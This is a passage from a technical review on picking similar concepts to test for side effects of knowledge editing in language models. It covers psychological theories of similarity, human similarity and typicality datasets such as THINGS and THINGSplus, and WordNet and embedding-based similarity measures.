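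Asymmetry may matter more when a test includes the name of a category. In *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used three collections of word associations, in which people see one word and say what it brings to mind. Associations were strongly one-sided when one word named a kind of the other, as with tulip and flower, but roughly balanced between opposites. This is only indirect evidence about similarity, because associations measure relatedness rather than likeness.

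The triangle inequality is harder to test. In Tversky's example, Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly similar. Suppose people rate these dissimilarities as 2, 3 and 9. Since 9 is more than 2 plus 3, the ratings seem to violate the inequality. But the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, and if we add 5 to every rating we get 7, 8 and 14, which satisfy it. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) explains that adding a large enough constant always makes the ratings satisfy the triangle inequality.

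In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (1982), Tversky and Gati avoided this problem by assuming that distances add up when items differ in only one way. For example, if three figures differ only in height, the distance from the shortest to the tallest should equal the sum of the two smaller steps. Adding a constant to every distance would break this equality, because the sum would include the constant twice and the single distance would include it once. The assumption therefore fixed the constant, which let them compare figures that differed in one way with figures that differed in two. Using house plants, parallelograms, simple faces and histograms, they found that people judged items differing in both ways to be more dissimilar than the triangle inequality allowed.

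The result makes sense if people give extra credit for an exact match. Two figures of the same height have such a match, but not when they differ in both height and tilt. Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, found more direct evidence for this extra credit. In a study of 244 students, giving two figures a new attribute with the same value made them seem more similar. In a geometric model, this should have no effect, because the distance between equal values is zero.

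Judgments of how similar two relations are can break the same rules, which is relevant to knowledge editing because an edit changes a relation between a subject and an object. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, asked people how similar the relation in one pair of words was to the relation in another. Reversing the order of the pairs made a significant difference in 77 of 500 comparisons, when about 25 would be expected by chance. Angry and smile, followed by exhausted and run, got an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, but only 2.4 in the opposite order. They also give an example like Jamaica and Russia, in which nurse and patient are related much like mother and baby, and mother and baby much like frog and tadpole, but nurse and patient are not related like frog and tadpole.

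A violin is like a guitar because both have strings, and a guitar is like a drum kit because rock bands use both, but a violin is not much like a drum kit. Testers should therefore be wary of finding neighbours by moving from one similar item to the next.

Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson found another problem in 1986 when they looked at nearest neighbours. On a flat map, at most five points can have the same point as their single nearest neighbour (or six, if ties count). The maximum is higher in more dimensions, but when points are scattered at random in a space of a few dimensions, a point is rarely the nearest neighbour of very many others. Across 100 datasets, most of those about perception stayed within the limits expected from a geometric model, but many of those about concepts did not. The model failed worst on sets that included a focal item, such as the word "fruit" in a list of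 fruits, because that item was the nearest neighbour of so many others.

Most interventions in this field concern concepts and facts, where the geometric model did worst. For example, if someone chose the nearest neighbour of each of 20 instruments from a list that contained "musical instrument", they might test that phrase repeatedly. Keeping category names out of the list could prevent this.

### Can the geometric model be repaired?

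Defenders of the geometric model have proposed several additions. In 1978, Carol Krumhansl suggested that similarity depends on how crowded the space is as well as on distance. People make finer distinctions where there are many items, so two points in a crowded region seem less alike than two points equally far apart in an empty one. If $\delta(a)$ is the density of items around $a$, the adjusted distance is

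$$\tilde d(a,b)=d(a,b)+u\,\delta(a)+v\,\delta(b).$$

When $u$ is larger than $v$, the density around the subject of the comparison counts more than the density around the item it is compared to. If China lies in a denser region than North Korea, China seems further from North Korea than North Korea does from China.

Others have added a *bias* term for each item, which represents how readily people choose it regardless of the comparison. People who hear "leopard" may say "tiger" more often than the reverse simply because "tiger" is a more common word. Tversky accepted that this happens, but he used the same-or-different task with letters partly to rule out a preference for certain answers.

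The dispute is narrower than it looks. If the weights of features simply add up, the contrast model becomes

$$S(a,b)=(\theta+\alpha+\beta)\,f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A)-\beta f(B).$$

This has one part that is the same in both directions and one term for each item, like a geometric model with bias terms. For the viola and the violin, the symmetric part is 10, and the whole gap between 3.4 and 1.6 comes from the violin having nine features and the viola six. We therefore can't tell from asymmetric judgments whether people compare features or measure distances. Bias terms can also let one item be the nearest neighbour of many others. The bonus for matching features is harder to explain with a geometric model.

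There are also two replies to the objection based on the triangle inequality. First, if attention shifts from location to politics between comparisons, the weights change, and distances calculated with different weights don't have to satisfy the inequality together. Second, if dissimilarity levels off for things that are far apart, as Shepard's law might suggest, small dissimilarities no longer add up to large ones, and Tversky and Gati's extra assumption fails. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that this second approach can produce a valid distance, but they don't think it fits all the human data.

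For a tester, it matters more whether the asymmetry helps in choosing tests. If "tiger" scores highly only because it's a common word, averaging the two directions usefully reduces the effect of word frequency. But if the asymmetry reflects how knowledge of one thing depends on knowledge of another, averaging discards information about where to look for damage.

Victor and colleagues offer a way to check whether similarity judgments are symmetric. Suppose most people say the violin is closer to the viola than to the cello, the viola is closer to the cello than to the violin, and the cello is closer to the violin than to the viola. No symmetric distance can produce this circle, because each of the three distances would have to be smaller than the next. The check needs questions that name a reference item. If people only pick the odd one out of three, the choice frequencies can never form such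 a circle, so the data will look symmetric within each triplet even if people's judgments aren't.

Testers can compute directional similarity with an existing method. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) built a version of the contrast model that a neural network can learn, and used it in place of the usual geometric comparisons. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch with the new components, it predicted text better with 34.8% fewer parameters. Results were mixed when they fine-tuned an existing GPT-2. They were trying to improve the network itself, and nobody seems to have used the method to choose test neighbours.

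### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more basic objection in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He argued that counting shared properties can't tell us which things are similar, because every pair of things shares the same number. Suppose the world contains only a violin, a cello and a hammer, and that having a property just means belonging to some group of these objects. The violin and the cello are together in two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. The violin and the hammer are also together in two groups. In general, if there are $n$ things, every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties.

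Goodman argued that counting only important properties gives no fixed measure of similarity, because importance changes with every shift of context and interest. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Goodman called "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled", because once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilos means only that they both weigh 20 kilos.

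The contrast model has the same problem, because someone has to choose the features. Tversky acknowledged that people first extract a limited list of relevant features from everything they know, and his theory starts after that step. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, adds that people already rely on similarity to recognise features. To count "uses a bow" as one feature shared by the violin and the double bass, we have to judge that the two bows, and the ways of holding them, are similar enough.

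Experiments support Goodman's view that similarity is changeable. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. In the 1970s, including Poland would have made people think about which countries were communist, whereas including Norway drew attention to geography.

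Medin and colleagues found that people can judge opposites to be more similar when a third word is present. On a nine-point scale, students gave black and white an average similarity of 2.2 when they saw only those two words. The average rose to 4.0 when they rated black against white and red at the same time. They also rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when the pairs appeared separately, but as more similar to sunset when all three words appeared together.

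Medin and colleagues nevertheless disagreed with Goodman's conclusion. They argued that comparing two things brings out certain respects in a regular way. In one of their experiments, people described an ambiguous shape that could be seen as having three or four prongs. They tended to see the same number of prongs as there clearly were in the shape next to it. Across all the ambiguous shapes, descriptions that fitted the neighbouring shape outnumbered those that didn't by about three to one. Goodman had compared similarity to a chameleon, and Medin and colleagues replied that it was more like "two yoked chameleons", each limiting how the other can change.

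The changes in the Austria experiment were regular too. Tversky first had other people sort the same countries into pairs, and their pairings predicted which way the similarity judgments would shift. He argued that features count for more when they help to divide up the items in front of people. He also describes an experiment by Lennart Sjöberg in which people rated a banjo, a violin, a harp and an electric guitar as more similar to one another when a clarinet was added to the list. Having strings helps to divide up the list only when the clarinet is on it. Part of this effect could come from people keeping their average rating constant, although Tversky found a similar effect with countries after ruling that out.

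Medin and colleagues also thought that Goodman had overlooked why people use overall similarity. We learn little about one thing from another if they share only one known property, but if they are alike in many ways, we can guess that they share further properties. A side-effect test relies on this kind of guess, since the tester expects that what happens to the model's knowledge of violins may also happen to its knowledge of things that are like violins in many ways.

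The reply to Goodman seems good enough for choosing test questions, but it doesn't establish one correct neighbourhood for each target. Different measures of similarity don't always agree, even for the same items. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which similarity ratings correlated at only about −0.59 with the time people took to tell two items apart. (The sign is negative because people took longer over more similar items.) Goodman accepted that laboratory measurements could set a standard for simple qualities such as hue if several methods gave closely matching results, but he doubted that this would give a constant measure of overall similarity for whole objects.

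A tester should therefore ask people to judge similarity in a *stated respect*, and report that respect along with the exact question and the list of items people saw. If asked how similar other instruments are to a violin in the way they are played, people would rate the viola and the cello highly, but if asked about the music written for them, they might rate the flute highly. For the Challenger disaster, volunteers could sort the same 16 subjects once by cause, once by connection with space travel and once by date.

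## How are human similarity and typicality measured, and which data can be reused?

Psychologists measure similarity by having people rate pairs of items, pick the odd one out of three, list an item's features or say what a word brings to mind. They mostly use rating scales to measure *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. These tasks measure different kinds of closeness, so the choice of task affects which neighbours a tester finds. Several large collections of answers are free to download.

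### Rating pairs of items

In the simplest task, people see two items and rate how alike they are, for example from 1 to 9. The average ratings put every pair on one scale, which makes it easy to choose items at different distances from a target. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 528 for 33 musical instruments to about 1.7 million for 1,854 objects. Different people also use the scale differently, and their ratings shift with the other items on the list, as the experiment with black, white and red showed.

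Having people arrange many pictures on a screen, with similar ones close together, can be quicker. *MM-MDS* (Hout, Goldinger and Brady, 2014) used this method for 240 categories of object, with 16 or 17 photographs in each. A single arrangement has only two dimensions, so it can't show every way the items differ. The photographs in each category show different examples of the same kind of object, so this collection would be more useful for testing an image generator than for finding neighbours of the violin.

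Without careful instructions, people may give high similarity ratings to things that merely go together, such as a violin and a bow. The instructions for SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs published in 2015, told raters to judge likeness and give low scores to pairs that were only associated. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional word embeddings have had trouble predicting these ratings. Most words in SimLex-999 appear in only one or two pairs, so it can't be used to look up the neighbours of a chosen target. It is better suited to checking whether another similarity measure can tell likeness from association.

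### Choosing the odd one out

In a *triplet task*, people see three items and choose the one that is least like the other two. They don't need a rating scale, and the third item helps them decide which qualities to compare. In an example from *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, because the tomato and milk are both food. If the third item is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

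The largest collection of this kind uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) published 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Participants worked online, earned ten cents per 20 choices and typically took just under three seconds per choice. They saw photographs without labels, and the researchers didn't tell them what should make an object the odd one out. The researchers discarded about 15% of the answers they collected, mainly from people who answered too fast or too repetitively.

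There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, so even this collection covers less than half a percent of them. To estimate the rest, Zheng and colleagues developed SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), which gives each object a score of zero or more on several dozen dimensions. The similarity of objects $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the products of their scores:

$$S_{ij}=\sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}.$$

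The probability that people put $i$ and $j$ together, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is then

$$P(i,j \mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

In an invented example with only two dimensions, "musical" and "fits in one hand", the violin scores 1.5 and 1, the cello 1.5 and 0, and the hammer 0 and 1. The similarity is 2.25 for violin and cello, 1 for violin and hammer, and 0 for cello and hammer. The model therefore predicts that 72% of people will pick the hammer as the odd one out, 21% the cello and 8% the violin.

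A program finds the scores that make people's choices most probable, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary scores towards zero. Nobody chooses the dimensions in advance. The 2019 version had 49 and the 2023 version has 66. Researchers can mostly interpret the dimensions by looking at the objects that score highest on each. One dimension concerns plants, for example, and another desserts. Zheng and colleagues also tried distances instead of products, as in a geometric model, and got slightly worse predictions.

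SPoSE can estimate the similarity of objects that nobody has compared directly. Zheng and colleagues took 48 objects from 48 different categories, removed every triplet containing two of them from the training data, and collected judgments on all 17,296 triplets of the 48. The predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the observed ones.

This is good evidence about broad differences, such as whether a violin is more like a hammer or a banana. Fine differences are harder to measure, because most random triplets mix unrelated things. A rough calculation suggests that only about 24 of the 4.70 million choices compared three musical instruments with one another. The order in which SPoSE places other instruments around the violin therefore depends mostly on triplets that also included other kinds of objects. The extra data still helped. Hebart and colleagues compared SPoSE's predictions with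 eight older sets of ratings within categories such as animals and vehicles, and the larger collection improved the predictions for seven of them.

Three other datasets could fill some of the gaps. *Data Repository for the "Levels" dataset* (Born) describes odd-one-out judgments collected in 2024 at several levels of abstraction, from broad categories to finer distinctions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* extends the method to 200 kinds of material, using 1.8 million judgments. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* applies it to videos of actions and finds 28 dimensions. All of these collections use pictures or videos, so colour and shape may influence the judgments more than they should for testing a text-only model.

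### Listing features and free association

The best-known feature lists are the McRae norms of 2005 and the CSLB norms of 2014. *Norms* are published tables of average human responses to a standard set of items. For these lists, hundreds of people wrote down properties of ordinary objects. For a hammer, they might write that it is a tool, is heavy and is used to hit nails. According to Zheng and colleagues, the McRae norms contain 2,526 features of 541 objects, and the CSLB norms contain 5,929 features of 638 objects.

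When people list an object's features, they leave many out. They rarely mention what nearly all objects have in common, and Zheng and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to say you can throw a tomato unless they have a particular situation in mind. The norms also treat each feature as present or absent, although the number of people who listed it gives some idea of its importance. Because features are missing, the lists are more useful for writing test questions than for calculating precise similarity scores.

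The Small World of Words project has collected free associations in English for more than 12,000 words. These measure *relatedness*, so for a violin they should find neighbours such as the bow and the orchestra, which a list of *similar* things would leave out. However, a missing association is hard to interpret. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.27% of the word pairs in these data have a link. Some of the unlinked pairs are surely related, but nobody gave one word in response to the other.

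Combining datasets can also distort the choice of neighbours. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) could match only about 67% of THINGS objects to a word in the Small World of Words, partly because the study required exact matches and excluded words with two meanings. Natural things were more likely to have a match than manufactured objects. Huynh attributes this to how the Small World of Words built its word list, starting from earlier norms and adding common responses. A tester who required every neighbour to appear in both datasets would therefore have too few questions about manufactured objects.

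### How typical is a chime?

In 1973, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had people rate how well six items in each of eight categories fitted their idea of the category. The ratings predicted how quickly other people could confirm sentences such as "a robin is a bird". For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), she had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture and weapons. Her instructions explained that a retriever is "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which you prefer.

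The students' average ratings were very consistent. When Rosch split the students into two random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. The students agreed most at the top of the scale. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the best example the highest possible rating.

Typicality is closely related to similarity. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had people list the features of items that others had already rated for typicality. Typical items shared the most features with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories. How often people see an item seems to matter less. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that we see both rugs and tables every day, but tables are much more typical furniture.

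The typicality norms in *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023) are newer and cover many more categories (53, containing 1,448 of the THINGS objects). People ranked eight members of a category from most to least typical, and at least 50 people judged each item. They could put an unfamiliar word in a separate box, so that they wouldn't rank it low just because they didn't know it. Among 33 musical instruments, the guitar is the most typical and the chime the least.

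THINGSplus asks a slightly different question from Rosch's. Stoinski and colleagues used the game show *Family Feud* to explain typicality, telling people that a more typical item is one that more people would say first. The ratings may therefore partly measure how easily a word comes to mind. Their correlation with Rosch's ratings on 207 shared items was 0.74, which is fairly high, but ratings of individual items could still differ noticeably. The different question and the half-century between the studies could each explain some of these differences.

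A typicality score also applies to only one category. THINGSplus scores only the members of each category, so about 97% of the possible object-category pairs have no score. Huynh warns against treating the missing scores as zeros, because a hammer would then score zero as a weapon even though it would work fairly well as one.

### The edge of a category

Some categories have no sharp boundary. For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge whether items belonged to various categories, using the same 540 item-category pairs in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. Some disagreements are about where to draw the line, such as how strenuous an activity must be to count as a sport. In other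 cases, people may be using different criteria.

Hampton reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the more typical an item was, the more likely people were to count it as a category member. Some exceptions were unfamiliar items, and others were items that people associated with a category but did not think belonged to it. A tester who wants to find borderline cases should therefore collect yes-or-no membership judgments as well as typicality ratings.

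A test set that contains only typical members of a category can miss damage at the category's edge. Suppose an engineer makes a model forget about weapons, and a tester checks whether it still knows about tools. If the tester chose only the most typical tools in THINGSplus, where the hammer ranks first, they would probably never ask about objects that only some norms classify as weapons. For example, THINGSplus lists scissors and chainsaws as weapons, but some other norms don't, and Rosch's list of weapons includes ropes and rocks, which THINGSplus leaves out. If forgetting spreads from weapons to other objects, these doubtful cases seem more likely to be affected than a screwdriver.

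Typical members, like popular Wikipedia pages, may also be unusually hard to damage. And because they share so many features, ten typical instruments may cover less of the category than ten chosen from the whole range between guitar and chime. Nobody seems to have tested whether damage from an intervention depends on typicality, but including a few atypical and borderline items takes little extra work.

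The older typicality data are now easy to use because *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) digitised and released both of Rosch's sets and McCloskey and Glucksberg's. The paper's count of 1,049 items in 34 categories includes repeats, because categories such as fruit appear in more than one study. The release has 449 items from McCloskey and Glucksberg, but their original experiment had 540 pairs, so anyone interested in borderline cases would need to check whether some are missing. McCloskey and Glucksberg's data also go beyond physical objects. One of their categories is science, with candidates ranging from chemistry to advertising.

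### How much do people agree?

Average ratings can be very reliable even when individuals disagree. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability $R$ of the average over $n$ people:

$$R=\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

If the ratings of any two people correlate at $r=0.4$ on average, the mean ratings of 50 people have a reliability of 0.97, the same as the average that Stoinski and colleagues report for typicality in THINGSplus. So another 50 Americans would probably put the instruments in nearly the same order, even though any two people might differ quite a lot.

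Disagreement limits how well anything can predict a single person's answer. If 60% of people choose the hammer as the odd one out, 30% the cello and 10% the violin, the best possible guess is always "hammer", which is right 60% of the time. The *noise ceiling* is the average of this highest share over many triplets:

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_c\,p_t(c),$$

where $T$ is the number of triplets and $p_t(c)$ is the share of people who choose answer $c$ for triplet $t$.

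Zheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 67.3% from 614 triplets, each answered by at least 20 people. Random guessing would give 33.3%. SPoSE predicted 63.7% of the answers, which is about nine tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The 2023 version scored 64.1%, against ceilings of 67.7% and 68.7% on two newer sets of triplets.

These ceilings are probably a little too high. If 25 people answer a triplet and each of the three answers is equally likely to be chosen, the most popular one will get about 43% of the votes on average by chance, although the true ceiling is 33%. The error is smaller when people mostly agree.

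Much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person a triplet twice, the ceiling rose to 86.3%. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, but memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Average answers matter more than individual answers for choosing test items, and they are much easier to predict. In the experiment with 48 objects, SPoSE predicted only 59% of individual choices, but its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the averages.

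Agreement also depends on which property people compare. Huynh compared how much raters disagreed about each THINGS object with how much the objects' average ratings differed from one another. For size and for whether an object is man-made, the disagreement was about 40% as large as the differences between objects. It was slightly larger than those differences for how pleasant an object is, and three and a half times as large for how calming or exciting it is. A tester who has to specify a property would do well to choose one on which people broadly agree.

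### Other cultures, languages and kinds of expertise

Most of these data come from Americans. Rosch found correlations of at least 0.92 between students from the east and west coasts of the United States, but she excluded non-native English speakers. Everyone who rated items for THINGSplus lived in the United States, and Stoinski and colleagues say it would be interesting to know how well the results apply elsewhere. The THINGS object list also comes from American English.

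Similarity judgments may vary less between languages than category names do. In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues studied how speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars. The three groups divided the containers among names quite differently but agreed closely on which ones were similar. For a model that works in several languages, this is a reason to select neighbours by similarity and to be careful with typicality, which depends on a category having a name.

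Expertise can change similarity judgments. In 1997, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked several kinds of tree expert to sort species into groups. Taxonomists stayed fairly close to the scientific classification, whereas landscapers often grouped trees by their use in gardens and streets. If the target is a technical subject such as uranium, the public may not know enough about the possible neighbours to rate them sensibly. Specialists would know more, but a tester would have to decide which specialists to ask.

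### What the datasets cover

| Dataset | Task | Items | Kind of closeness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS triplets | odd one out of three photographs | 1,854 objects | overall likeness, including looks | few comparisons within a category |
| McRae norms | listing features | 541 objects | shared features | features that most objects have |
| CSLB norms | listing features | 638 objects | shared features | uses outside the usual setting |
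| Small World of Words | free association | over 12,000 words | relatedness | a missing link is hard to interpret |
| SimLex-999 | rating pairs | 999 word pairs | likeness without association | too few pairs to find neighbours |
| THINGSplus | ordering eight members of a category | 1,448 objects | typicality | no scores for non-members |
| 1970s studies released by Shani and colleagues | rating members of a category | 1,049 items, with repeats | typicality, some membership | old data from American students |

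According to the Vicco Group's *THINGS data* page, all the THINGS judgments are openly available. Stoinski and colleagues describe the wider database as free for academic purposes, so a company should check the terms before using it. Many of the original photographs are under copyright, so Stoinski and colleagues added one public-domain picture of each object.

These datasets are most useful when the target is an everyday object or a familiar category. They cover too few historical events and individual people to supply neighbours for the Challenger disaster or Britney Spears's conservatorship, so a tester would have to collect new judgments for such targets.

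## Can WordNet or embedding neighbours replace human judgments?

Human similarity data cover only a few thousand everyday things, so testers with other targets may want to choose neighbours automatically. They could use WordNet, a network of English concepts that George Miller and colleagues built by hand at Princeton, or embeddings, which programs learn from text. With either, a computer can score the similarity of almost any two common nouns in a fraction of a second.

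### The violin's place in WordNet

WordNet is an *ontology*, a network of concepts joined by relations such as "is a kind of". Each entry stands for one meaning, so words that mean the same thing share an entry, as "violin" and "fiddle" do in Open English WordNet, a version maintained by volunteers. A word with several meanings has several entries. "Bank" has at least two, according to *The Structure of a Wordnet*, part of the manual for Wn, a program that reads such networks.

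Most noun entries sit under a more general one. From the violin, it takes ten links to reach the top:

violin → bowed stringed instrument → stringed instrument → musical instrument → device → instrumentality → artifact → whole → object → physical entity → entity

This chain comes from the *stringed_instrument.n.01* page of BEHAVIOR, a Stanford robotics project that sorts its simulated objects by WordNet category. An "instrumentality" is any artifact that helps to achieve some end. If "entity" is level 1, the violin is at level 11.

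Entries with the same parent are siblings. ConceptNet, a larger network that includes WordNet's links, lists the cello, viola, viol and double bass as siblings of the violin on its page *en bowed stringed instrument*.

### Path, Wu–Palmer and Resnik scores

The simplest score depends only on the number of links, $\ell$, on the shortest route between two entries:

$$\text{path}(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+\ell(a,b)}.$$

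The Wu–Palmer score also takes account of how specific the items' shared category is. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed it to help a translation program choose between Chinese verbs for the English "break". If $c$ is the lowest category that contains both items, the usual version for WordNet is

$$\text{WP}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}.$$

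For the violin and the cello, $c$ is "bowed stringed instrument" at level 10, so the score is $20/22 = 0.91$. The flute is a woodwind, and its chain meets the violin's at "musical instrument", which gives $16/22 = 0.73$. The chain for the hammer, BEHAVIOR's *hammer.n.02*, runs through "hand tool", "tool" and "implement" and meets the violin's only at "instrumentality", which gives $12/21 = 0.57$.

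| Compared with violin | Lowest shared category | Links | Path score | Wu–Palmer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cello | bowed stringed instrument (level 10) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| guitar | stringed instrument (level 9) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| flute | musical instrument (level 8) | 6 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| hammer | instrumentality (level 6) | 9 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

This order is sensible, but 0.57 is a surprisingly high score for a hammer. Any two manufactured objects share at least the top five levels of the tree, so a tester can't treat 0.5 as the middle of the scale.

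In 1995, Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, replaced the counting of links with a measure of how rare the shared category is:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\max_{c\,\in\,S(a,b)}\big[-\log p(c)\big].$$

Here $S(a,b)$ is the set of categories that contain both items, and $p(c)$ is the probability that a noun in ordinary text names $c$ or something below it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one noun in 100,000 names a bowed instrument, one in 5,000 a musical instrument of any kind, and one in 20 an instrumentality. Using natural logarithms, the violin's similarity to the cello is then 11.5, to the flute 8.5 and to the hammer 3.0. Resnik estimated the real probabilities from a million words of American English, too little to give reliable figures for rare categories.

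### Ties, uneven links and missing bows

None of these measures can rank the violin's siblings. The cello, viola, viol and double bass all get the same path score and the same Wu–Palmer score, so a tester who can include only two of them would need another way to choose. Resnik's measure produces even more ties because it ignores how far each item lies below the shared category. For example, the flute, the piccolo and the trumpet would all be equally similar to the violin.

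The links also vary in how large a difference in meaning they represent. Resnik points out that in the WordNet of the time, a single link led from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", and another from "phytoplankton" to "living thing". Some chains have as many as fifteen levels, especially in biology, where WordNet includes both scientific and everyday categories. Two siblings at level $D$ always have a Wu–Palmer score of $(D-1)/D$, however alike they are, so siblings score 0.93 at level 15 but 0.80 at level 5. If a tester included everything that scored at least 0.9, siblings would qualify only at level 10 or deeper.

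Choosing the wrong sense of a word can cause worse errors. In Resnik's results, tobacco scored as more similar to horse (8.26) than to alcohol (7.63) or sugar (3.56), because "horse" is also slang for heroin, a narcotic like tobacco. Testers can avoid this by comparing specific entries instead of words. For the hammer, that means using the entry for the hand tool, not the one for the part that strikes a piano string.

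These measures also miss things that go together without being alike. Wn's documentation gives "spatula" a Wu–Palmer score of 0.8 with "utensil" but only 0.2 with "pancake". WordNet does record some of these connections. The parts it lists for a violin include the chin rest and the fiddlestick (another name for the bow), according to ConceptNet's *en violin (n, artifact)*. But the three measures follow only "is a kind of" links, so a tester who wants the bow has to look up the parts separately. "Orchestra" is harder to find from "violin" because WordNet classes it as a group of people.

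The items with the highest scores may be part of the target rather than neighbours. ConceptNet lists Amati, Guarnerius and "Stradavarius" as kinds of violin. An Amati is one level below the violin, so its Wu–Palmer score is $22/23 = 0.96$, higher than the cello's. If an engineer wants a model to forget violins, knowledge of Amati violins is part of the target. Testers should therefore remove everything below the target from the list of neighbours. WordNet makes this easy and is useful for marking where the target ends.

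### Neighbours in an embedding

To build an embedding, a program typically learns from the words that surround each word in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two lists, treated as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

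Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the earlier example, with the dimensions "musical" and "fits in one hand", the violin is (1.5, 1), the cello (1.5, 0) and the hammer (0, 1). The violin's cosine similarity is therefore 0.83 to the cello and 0.55 to the hammer.

*Static* embeddings, such as word2vec, give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. This causes trouble when a word has two meanings. *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models* (Varma, 2019) repeats the example of "belt", which is close to both "asteroid" and "buckle". Because "belt" has only one position, it pulls "asteroid" and "buckle" closer together than they should be.

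*Contextual* embeddings come from language models and change with the sentence, so "belt" has different numbers in an article about astronomy and one about trousers. A tester therefore has to choose which sentences to use. One solution is to average the embeddings from many sentences that use a word in the same sense. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) used an embedding of this kind, with separate entries for the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball.

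Even with the senses separated, that embedding mixes likeness with relatedness. In it, "vehicle" had a similarity of 0.85 to "car", 0.82 to "headlight", 0.70 to "sled" and 0.59 to "hot-air balloon". Sleds and hot-air balloons are vehicles and a headlight is only part of one, but "headlight" scores higher because writers mention headlights in much the same contexts as cars. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" end up close together for the same reason. Including related words could help a side-effect test, since erasing the concept of vehicles might well damage what a model knows about headlights. But the tester can't tell from a score of 0.82 whether two words are alike or merely related, and so can't tell which kind of question to ask.

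Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions. Zhang and colleagues, who studied one-sided word associations, derived directional scores from embeddings. For static embeddings, they converted the overlap between two words' embeddings into the probability that the first word would bring the second to mind rather than any other word. For BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, they took Wikipedia paragraphs containing both words, hid one, and averaged the probability BERT gave the hidden word.

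Another problem is that a few items can turn up as neighbours of almost everything. If we list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 words, each word appears on ten lists on average. In an embedding with hundreds of numbers per word, some words, called *hubs*, tend to appear on far more lists, while others appear on none. Hubs often lie near the average of the whole collection. For example, suppose the violin is (3, 1), the hammer is (3, −1) and the word "thing" is at their average, (3, 0). The violin and the hammer have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.95 with "thing", so "thing" is the nearest neighbour of both.

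Subtracting the average, (3, 0), from every item removes this effect. The violin and the hammer then point in opposite directions, and "thing" no longer has a direction. Testers can also require two items to be on each other's neighbour lists, although that may exclude useful neighbours, as requiring two-way Wikipedia links excluded Florence. At a minimum, they should count how often each neighbour appears across their targets, because a word that appears for violins, uranium and golf is probably a hub.

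### Agreement with human ratings

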